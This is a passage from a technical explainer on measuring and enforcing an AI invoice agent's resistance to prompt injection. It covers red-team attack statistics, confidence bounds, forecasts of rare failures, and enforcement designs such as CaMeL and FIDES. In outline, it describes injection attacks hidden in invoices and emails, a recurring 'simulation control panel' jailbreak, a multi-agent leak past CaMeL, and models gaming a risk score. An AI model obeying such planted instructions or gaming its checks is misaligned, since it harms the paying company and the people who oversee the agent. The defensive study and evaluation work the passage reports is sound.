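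| Nasr and colleagues | Varies with the test used for each defence | Software with ample computing power, and over 500 people | Varies with the defence |
| Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts by contestants, including experiments | 464 members of the public | A harmful action, in most scenarios hidden from the user |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios in which every attack failed | 16 cooperating copies of an AI model | One harmless action, almost exactly as specified |

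Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they evaluated each defence with the tests its designers had used.

An attack success rate can change enormously depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, the rate for Opus 4.5 is 0.5% by attempt and 35% by scenario. For Gemini 4 Argon, attackers with the full budget broke 34 of 100 scenarios. If they used all 320 queries in each of the other 66, they made at least 21,120 queries without success, so no more than about 0.16% of their queries worked. This rate and Opus 4.5's 0.5% are not comparable, and they don't show that Gemini 4 Argon is three times as secure. The automated search ended as soon as one attack worked, whereas contestants could keep using an attack that had succeeded. The scenarios, the attackers and the definition of success also differed.

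To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to run both through the same scenarios with the same attacker, budget and scoring. The company should insist on this when choosing between two vendors. It can use the vendors' own test results to judge how seriously each one tests, but not to decide which agent is safer.

### Reporting resistance as a curve

Some people object that this kind of testing is pointless because any system fails against an attacker with unlimited resources. They argue that an evaluator who finds no failure has only shown that she stopped searching too soon.

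The objection's premise is probably right for today's language models. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved", and the strongest attacker succeeded against every model they tested in at least one scenario. The objection doesn't apply to good ciphers, because breaking one would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues note that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors offers no comparable protection.

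But the company is not facing an unlimited attacker. It wants to know what one fraudster can do in three weeks, for a prize of at most about $200,000. A single verdict of "secure" or "broken" can't answer that, whereas a curve can. For an attacker $a$ and a budget of $k$ attempts, let

$$R(k,a)=\frac{\text{scenarios in which } a \text{ fails in all of the first } k \text{ attempts}}{\text{all scenarios}}.$$

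As $k$ grows, $R$ either falls or stays level. At the far end of the curve, where the attacker is unlimited, $R$ may well be zero. The authoriser looks at the part of the curve that the declared attacker can reach. Kurakin and colleagues report a few points on the curve for several models.

| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 queries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
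|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

These points show large differences between the models that the objection would hide. All four can fail, but a company using Kimi K3 would be relying on a model that even the weaker attacker could nearly always turn against it, while the same attacker gave up against Gemini 4 Argon. The table also shows that results at one query budget are a poor guide to results at a larger one. Between 150 and 320 queries, the number of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon failed rose from 13 to 34. Its resistance was still falling when the budget ran out, so these figures are not a sound basis for predicting what would happen at 1,000 queries.

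Kurakin and colleagues' 320 queries are more like the fraudster's practice on his copy than like real invoices. The evaluator therefore keeps the number of real invoices at 200 and plots the curve against the number of practice queries, up to as many as the fraudster could run in three weeks.

She also needs a separate curve for each strength of attacker. The declared fraudster has paid access to the same model the agent uses. If that model is Gemini 4 Argon, the column for the strongest attacker applies. Kurakin and colleagues removed the safety filters from their attacking Gemini models. The public service might refuse to help a fraudster, but the company shouldn't depend on that, because anyone can download an open model and use it without the developer's permission. When three open models attacked Gemini 4 Argon in the same study, it resisted in about 97% to 100% of scenarios within 150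 queries. Those figures suggest how well it would resist a fraudster limited to freely available models. They will probably fall as open models improve, so each curve needs a date.

Testers should also state whether the attackers could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without the prepared library of strategies. When each search started from nothing, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When the attackers could reuse what had worked before, that fell to 5%. A curve measured with attackers that can't reuse methods will make an agent look much safer than it is if criminals share theirs, as they might for an agent that 100 companies use.

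Suppose the invoice agent resists in all 30 measurement scenarios when the evaluator uses a weaker model for help, but in only 28 when the evaluator uses the strongest one. The agent has failed P1, because the declared fraudster could have used the strongest model. The company knows that the failure depends on a capable attacker, and the evaluator's notes show how many attempts the fraudster would have needed. The company can ask the vendor to improve the model and then pay for a fresh search, or it can use software that blocks the payment whatever the model outputs. Even a score of 30 out of 30 would leave some doubt, since 30 scenarios are a small sample of the frauds someone could try.

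## Working out what the test results show

After the failed test, the vendor improves the model and the evaluator attacks the invoice agent again. She designs 30 new attacks and sends each one 20 times to a copy of the agent. None of the 600 malicious invoices causes the agent to pay an unapproved account. The agent may be very hard to fool, or it may have a weakness that the 600 attempts happened to miss. A short calculation shows how large that weakness could be.

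### No successes in n trials

Let $p$ be the chance that one malicious invoice succeeds. If $p$ is the same for every invoice and no result affects another, the chance that all $n$ invoices fail is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1 in 100, for example, 600 failures in a row would happen only 0.24% of the time, so the evaluator can reasonably rule that value out. At 95% confidence, she rules out every value of $p$ that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

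$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 600 trials, the bound is 0.5% per attempt.

Even with a half-percent chance per attempt, the fraudster will more likely than not succeed at least once in his 200 attempts. His chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which equals $1 - 0.05^{k/n}$ at the largest value of $p$. With $k = 200$ and $n = 600$, this is 63%.

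| Trials without a success | Highest rate per attempt still possible | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 95% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

To show that the fraudster's chance is below 5%, the evaluator therefore needs about 11,700 trials without a success, or roughly 58 for every attempt he has. The company could instead reduce his attempts. If ordinary software blocked a supplier's mailbox after ten invoices naming an unapproved account, a fraudster who named one in every invoice would have 10 attempts instead of 200, and the 600 trials would be just enough.

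The 63% is the worst case that fits the evidence, not a prediction. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a belief about how likely each possible failure rate is and updates it with the results. They show that, for an observer who starts with almost no opinion, the chance of surviving a further time $t$ after a time $t_0$ without failure is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. If we count attempts instead of hours, the agent has a 600/800, or 75%, chance of resisting the next 200, which leaves the fraudster a 25% chance. The company would need 3,800 clean trials to reduce his chance to 5%. The authoriser has to know which method produced the number she is given, because the two measure different things. The calculations below use the confidence bound, which needs no starting belief.

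### When there are a few failures

P2 allows fewer than 1 wrong payment in 500 on ordinary invoices, so an evaluator expects to see some errors when she tests it. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to this case. If she finds $x$ errors in $n$ invoices, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which she would have had only a 5% chance of seeing $x$ errors or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

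When $x$ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula.

Suppose she runs 3,000 invoices from the company's archive and the agent gets 2 wrong. That is 1 in 1,500, a third of the error rate P2 allows. But the upper limit on the error rate is 0.21%, slightly above P2's 0.2%, so the test hasn't shown that P2 holds. To show that, she would have needed about 3,150 invoices with 2 errors, 2,370 with 1, or 1,500 with none. The company receives about 5,000 invoices a year, so its archive is large enough for any of these tests.

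She has to choose the number of invoices before she starts. If she could add more whenever the system narrowly failed, it would get several chances to pass by luck, and the method would give false assurance more than one time in twenty.

### Repeated attempts and misleading averages

In its hijacking tests of the 2024 model, CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attempts. It used five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals, and send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate over the five tasks rose from 57% with one try per attack to 80% with 25 tries.

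The average success rate stopped at 80% after 25 tries because some tasks were harder than others. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to nearly 100%, since the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion. The agent often followed an instruction to download and run a malicious program, for example, but seldom completed the theft of the files. Repetition adds little to an attack that already works almost every time, or to one that almost never does. But 25 straight failures don't show that an attack can't work, only that its success rate is probably below about 11% per try.

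An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 0.5% of the evaluator's attempts had succeeded across her 30 designs. Each design might work 0.5% of the time, which would give a fraudster who sent any one of them 200 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Or 29 designs might never work while the other works 15% of the time, and a fraudster who sent that one 200 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. He can practise on a copy of the agent, so he would probably find that design. The evaluator should therefore report the results for each design as well as the average.

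The Gray Swan contest shows the same unevenness. If contestants had spread their roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues report successful attacks in 13. Some of the difference may come from contestants concentrating on particular scenarios, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

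### When the trials depend on one another

The 0.5% bound assumes that all 600 trials are independent. But the evaluator sent 30 designs 20 times each, and an agent that recognises a fraud once will probably recognise it again. If only the designs count as independent, $n$ is 30, and the bound becomes 9.5% for the share of designs that would succeed at least once in 20 tries. A fraudster who sent ten designs 20 times each would still have up to a 63% chance of at least one success, because ten is a third of 30, just as 200 is a third of 600. If he sent 200 different designs once each, the test would rule out very little.

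The truth may lie between these two extremes. Statisticians often adjust for grouped results with an effective number of trials,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of repeats per design and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means that repeats are independent, and 1 means that they always give the same result.

| Correlation between repeats | Effective number of trials | Approximate bound |
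|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 57 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, so she needs evidence from elsewhere. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, although attacks on those models rarely worked overall. This suggests a correlation of about 0.5 or more, which would make her 600 trials equivalent to at most about 57 independent trials.

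She would learn more from new designs than from further repeats, but repeats can reveal attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that works one time in 20 would usually fail if she sent it only once, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

Attack designs that differ from one another may still not be independent. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks, all by one contestant, that differed only slightly. Each presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel that the model had to obey. Versions of this attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If an evaluator's 30 designs were all variations on one such idea, they would provide little more evidence than a single design.

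Confidence intervals that ignore this dependence are too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use office-style tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would produce an interval of that width. But contestants reused their own and each other's methods, so a second contest could easily give a result outside that range.

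The evaluator can avoid part of the problem by treating a whole campaign as one trial. In the adaptive test, she used up to 200 invoices in each scenario and revised her attack after every failure, so the attempts within a scenario were not independent. But each scenario had a single result, either a breach or no breach. If the agent resists in all 30 scenarios, she can say with 95% confidence that the same kind of campaign would succeed in at most 9.5% of similar scenarios. To get this limit below 5%, she needs 59 scenarios without a breach, or 11,800 invoices. That is almost the same number as before, but she no longer has to assume anything about how attempts within a campaign are related. She still has to assume that the scenarios are independent, which is doubtful if she attacks all of them with the same few ideas.

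### Attacks unlike those in the sample

A confidence bound applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled. For P2, she can draw invoices at random from the company's archive, and next year's invoices will probably be similar. Nobody can randomly sample the frauds that criminals will invent, so the bound for P1 applies only to the kinds of attack this evaluator would produce. If she hides all her instructions in the text of English-language PDFs, even a million failed attacks would not show whether the system resists instructions hidden in an image or written in Welsh.

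Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the reliability of an ordinary program varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody then knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Prediction is harder for attacks, because the fraudster looks for the conditions that the test left out.

A clean run is also evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this fault could make the program. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. So if the vendor changes the model after 500 clean trials, the evaluator can't add 100 trials on the new version and claim 600.

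The evaluator should report the bound with a list of the kinds of attack she tried. The company can also have another team design attacks without seeing her list. If that team breaks the agent with a method she never used, the authoriser will know that the bound covered too few kinds of attack, however many trials it was based on.

### Very low failure rates

Some systems need a failure rate so low that no practical test could confirm it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, an engineer would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

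Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that show up most often are the first to go. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military command system in which engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected average wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. It is now widely accepted that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, this is also recognised in the international safety standard IEC 61508.

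The invoice agent is easier to test than a flight computer because it handles few inputs and an evaluator can run many copies faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure very low failure rates in such cases. In their example, where each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, but one that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years.

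Suppose the company wants to show that ordinary errors send fewer than 1 payment in a million to an unapproved account. The agent would have to process about 3 million test invoices without making such an error. At 30 seconds per invoice, 100 copies of the agent could finish in under 11 days. But the company would take 600 years to receive that many invoices. The evaluator would therefore have to generate nearly all of them, and generated invoices may lack the unusual documents that cause real errors.

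Having another AI system check every payment would not remove the need for this testing, because the company can't safely multiply the two systems' error rates to estimate how often both will fail. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that 1 invoice in 100 is a badly crooked scan, and that the agent and the checker each get 20% of those wrong and make no other mistakes. Each then has an error rate of 1 in 500, and multiplying the two rates suggests that both will fail on only 1 invoice in 250,000. They actually both fail on 1 in 2,500, which is 100 times as often, even though neither system influences the other.

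Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims extremely high reliability needs strong grounds for confidence before testing begins. A company that wants that level of assurance for P1 would have to get most of it from how the payment software works.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that records only success or failure loses information about near misses. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries and one that works once in a billion will probably both fail when an evaluator tries them, but the first is a much stronger warning. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in success rate to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

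For each query in the test, they measure or estimate the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line gives the score that they expect only one query in 100,000 to exceed, even if the test contained only 1,000 queries.

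In the invented example below, the score rises by 0.4 each time queries become ten times rarer.

| How rare the query is | Score | Chance of the unwanted behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.2 | 0.012% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.8 | 0.24% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |

Even the most dangerous query in a test of 1,000 would usually fail if sent once. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the most dangerous one is expected to succeed about one time in 15.

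Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the most dangerous one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

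The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the scores continue along the same line. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who change their queries in response to the model. Their deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests because they needed to measure the true answer. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but they haven't shown it. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful answer as a substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, which takes more compute to measure.

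*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the model. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how likely it is under the original model relative to the altered one. This requires access to the model's internal parameters, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

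Testing a model with only one answer per request can miss many of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording can also make a harmful answer more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

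Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues used, because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. The split was also random, so both sets must have contained different wordings of the same requests.

The method did worse in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user messages marked as toxic, to forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 messages to predict the highest probability among 2,050, and their prediction was about 60 times too small.

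Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. They checked for such leaks and found none.

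They trace large underestimates partly to rare kinds of input missing from the test, and these gaps are the main obstacle to using such forecasts for P1. The company might use a forecast to estimate how often strange but honest invoices will confuse the agent, but the fraudster changes his approach after each failure. If a forged reply from the finance director would fool the agent and the evaluator never tried one, the scores from her other attacks would not reveal that weakness.

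## Enforcing properties by design and proving them

Testing a model can't rule out attacks that the evaluator didn't think of. For P1, which forbids payments to unapproved accounts, the company can stop relying on the model. Its payment software can check every account against the approved list and refuse to pay any account that isn't on it. The fraudster may still persuade the agent to request a payment to him, but the software won't pay it. The payment software then serves as an enforcement component, which is ordinary software outside the model that permits or blocks the model's actions.

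James Anderson set out three requirements for such a component in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. It must check every action, the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The company's original design fails the first requirement because the agent holds a bank login and could pay somebody without going through the payment software. The company therefore moves the login into the payment software and gives the agent only a way to request payments. The agent could still bypass the software if it found a clerk's bank password in an old email. The second requirement is easier to meet because the agent can already read the approved list but not change it. For the third, a reviewer can read a short program that compares an account number with a list, but nobody can review a language model that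 way.

### One request through CaMeL

Few actions are as easy to check as a payment to a listed account. An email to a supplier, for example, may be harmless or may disclose the company's bank balance, depending on where its contents came from. CaMeL, an enforcement component described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), tracks where the contents came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

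Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay today's invoice from Hartley Supplies and let the supplier know. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

1. The "privileged" model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail    = find_email(sender="Hartley Supplies", date="today")
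details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and invoice number", mail)
account = look_up_approved_account("Hartley Supplies")
pay(account, details.amount)
send_email("Hartley Supplies", "We have paid " + details.invoice_number)
```

2. The interpreter starts the program. It fetches the email and stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and the invoice number. If the email contains planted instructions, they can make this model return false values but can't add a step to the program.
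4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others. Here the amount depends on a supplier's email, while the account depends only on the clerk's request and the approved list.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call, its details and their tags, then allows or denies it.

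The policy is necessary because an attacker who can't change the program may still change the data it uses. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice agent couldn't work under that rule, since every amount comes from a supplier's email. The company would have to require a trusted source for the recipient's account but accept amounts up to $2,000 from the invoice.

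CaMeL checks its policies only as the program runs, so it may detect a violation after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues propose an extension that checks the whole program before it runs. It can establish, for example, that no path through the program reaches a payment before the account lookup. If a path does, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the program. The check treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

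CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent passes parts of the work to four others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered every model's completion rate, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no policies, so the entire loss came from separating the models, and a company's own policies could block further tasks. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write its program before it has seen any data. To do this, it needs a description of the exact form each tool's results will take, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add to the tool descriptions.

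On a second set of tasks, which contained planted attacks, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt might do better against it.

Other papers disagree on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the rival. *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have performed worse than the original. A company considering CaMeL would have to measure the drop in performance on its own invoices.

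### Tracking information with labels

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, is meant to let agents do more under similar protection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses each step after seeing the results of the last, instead of writing a complete program at the start. FIDES hides a result from the agent only if seeing it would make the agent's later decisions less trustworthy.

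Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only the people on both lists may read a text based on both:

$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}.$$

These labels would help the company enforce P3, which forbids disclosing account data. The company can label the record of a payment to Hartley as readable by finance staff and Hartley, and the account balance as readable by finance staff alone. The agent may then use the record to answer Hartley's question about a payment. If the reply also draws on the balance, only finance staff may read the reply, so FIDES blocks the email.

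FIDES can also let the agent get limited information from untrusted data. For example, a quarantined model can read an email and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it requests a meeting. A policy may let the agent act on that answer because it can't contain planted instructions, though an attacker can still make it wrong.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can guarantee a property called explicit secrecy. Take two sets of stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that look identical to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Write $g$ for the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that the results also look identical to the outsider:

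$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

Because $g$ is the same on both sides, the guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent delays Hartley's payment whenever the balance is low, Hartley learns something about the balance without receiving any data derived from it. The guarantee also doesn't cover clues such as timing. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical, because it would in effect stop an agent from doing anything outsiders could see once it had read a secret.

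Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, three attacks appeared to succeed, and the researchers examined them by hand and concluded that none had. But they had labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attackers will plant their instructions.

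The banking results are the most relevant to the invoice agent. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without policies and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with its policies. Many of these tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policies then blocked the payment because it depended on untrusted text. An invoice is this kind of file. Across all of AgentDojo, FIDES did better with o1, a stronger model at the time, and completed 16% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies.

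### What the newer theorems assume

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a guarantee that holds whatever the model does. In their design, the operator writes a contract that states what the agent may act on, which actions it may and may not take, how much of each resource it may use, and who may receive its findings. A monitor compares each proposed action with the contract and the record of earlier actions. Write $P$ for any finite sequence of actions the agent proposes, and $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ for those that the monitor lets through under contract $C$. The theorem is that

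$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P) \models C \quad \text{for every } P,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies".

The proof is short. The record starts empty, so it doesn't break the contract. The monitor then either refuses each action, which leaves the record unchanged, or admits it after confirming that it complies. The theorem holds whatever the model does, even if the model is confused, hijacked or hostile. It does assume that every action reaches the monitor, correctly described, before taking effect. This is the hard part to ensure in practice, and a proof can't guarantee it.

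*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that agents in high-stakes scientific work need a component like this. It concludes that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will tell trusted text from untrusted, because an attacker can imitate any wording that marks text as trusted. This argument supports the paper's case against guarantees, but it shows only that some attack has a chance of working, not how hard such an attack is to find. The evaluator's adaptive tests measure that difficulty.

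Their own design has a "command gate". The model picks an action from a fixed list, ordinary software decides whether to allow it, and a separate program carries it out. They prove that no output from the model can cause a forbidden action if the gate is correct and every action passes through it. This result is close to a definition of a working gate, so nearly all the assurance has to come from checking that a real gate meets those two conditions.

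Muruaga also built and tested the system he proposed for combining permissions safely. He assumed that the attacker had already taken control of the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work. This tests an enforcement component efficiently, because nobody has to find wording that fools the model. In AgentDojo, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the system, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The success rate of attacks that manipulated something, rather than stealing or destroying it, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' task completion rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

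| Proposal | What the theorem guarantees | What it assumes | What its authors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | Secret data does not flow directly to outsiders | Correct labels; trustworthy user requests and tool descriptions | Attacks and ordinary tasks in AgentDojo |
| Alignment contracts (David and colleagues) | No admitted action breaks the contract | The monitor receives every action, correctly described, before it takes effect | The core proofs, with proof-checking software; no working monitor |
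| Command gate (Bhattarai and Vu) | The system never carries out a forbidden action | The gate is correct and every action passes through it | Nothing yet; they propose targets, such as wrongly blocking less than 5% of actions |
| Agentic Principal Chain (Muruaga) | Forbidden combinations of actions do not occur; authority never grows as agents pass it on | A complete list of forbidden combinations; the system admits actions one at a time | 3,154 cases, including attacks by a compromised model |

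### The approved list outside the model

The invoice agent needs only a simple version of these designs. Let $L$ be the approved list, $a$ the account that the agent wants to pay, $m$ the amount in dollars, and $s$ the total already paid that day. The payment software sends a payment only if

$$a \in L, \qquad m \le 2{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s+m \le 10{,}000.$$

It also refuses all payments after a stop command, which covers P4. The reasoning David and colleagues use also shows that no sequence of requests from the agent can produce a payment to an account outside $L$. P1 now depends on the integrity of the list, the absence of any other route to the bank, and details of timing, rather than on how well the model resists persuasion.

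For example, P1 refers to the list as it stands when the payment goes out. If the software checks an account when a payment joins the queue, staff may remove the account from the list before the payment goes out. A check of the daily limit can fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent has paid $8,500 and requests two payments of $1,500 at once. If the software checks both against the same total, each appears to bring the total to exactly $10,000, and the company pays out $11,500. The software must therefore check payments one at a time, just before sending them. Muruaga's theorem about combinations of actions relies on the same precaution.

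The evaluator can now send requests straight to the payment software, as Muruaga did with his system, instead of sending the model about 11,700 malicious invoices. She tries an unapproved account, an account that staff removed a second earlier, and several payments at once. She also reviews the code and searches for any other way to reach the bank. Her findings about P1 remain valid when the vendor replaces the model, provided the payment software and its connections stay the same.

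The fraudster's best target is now the finance staff, since P1 relies on them to approve accounts correctly. He can write to them from the supplier's mailbox, say that the supplier has changed banks, and ask them to update the list. Staff would uncover the fraud if they called the supplier on a number the company already had, but no test of the agent would show whether they make that call.

An approved supplier could also bill $1,800 for goods it never delivered, and the payment software would allow the payment because the account is approved and the amount is within the spending limits. Those limits cap the loss but don't prevent it. The company could have the software compare each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record. This check would stop the fraud without relying on the model, as long as staff kept those records accurately.

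### When the proof holds and the system fails

A correct proof covers only what is in its description of the system. For example, when a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK, short for "key reinstallation attack". The attacker blocks the phone's final message, so the access point resends its previous one. A vulnerable phone then installs the same key again and resets the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. It encrypts new packets in the same way as earlier ones, which can allow the attacker to read them. The attacker never learns the key, so the properties in the proof still hold. The proof covered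 how the two sides agree on a key, but not when or how often a device installs it.

The company's payment software could fail in much the same way if a late confirmation from the bank made it repeat a payment. P1 doesn't rule out the duplicate, because the account is on the list both times. The software can prevent it by giving every invoice a payment number and refusing to use the same number twice.

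A guarantee can also hold for each part of a system and fail for the whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The first agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The second, which coordinated the others, put the summary into its request to the third, which sent messages. CaMeL had treated the database text as untrusted until then, but the third agent treated whatever the coordinator sent as its user's request. Its privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

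Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. Their software keeps anything derived from a tool's result out of the instruction channel. No attack in their tests succeeded after this change. The company avoids the problem for now by not letting the invoice agent delegate. If it later added a second agent to read scanned invoices, it would need to protect each agent and the connection between the two.

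Code can also fail to match the design it implements. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL's interpreter inherits features of Python that make programs hard to analyse before they run, which weakens any guarantee about where information can flow. Proof-checking software doesn't rule out such mismatches. David and colleagues used it to confirm that their theorems follow from their definitions, but they leave it to whoever installs a monitor to show that the real system matches those definitions.

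### Deciding what to enforce

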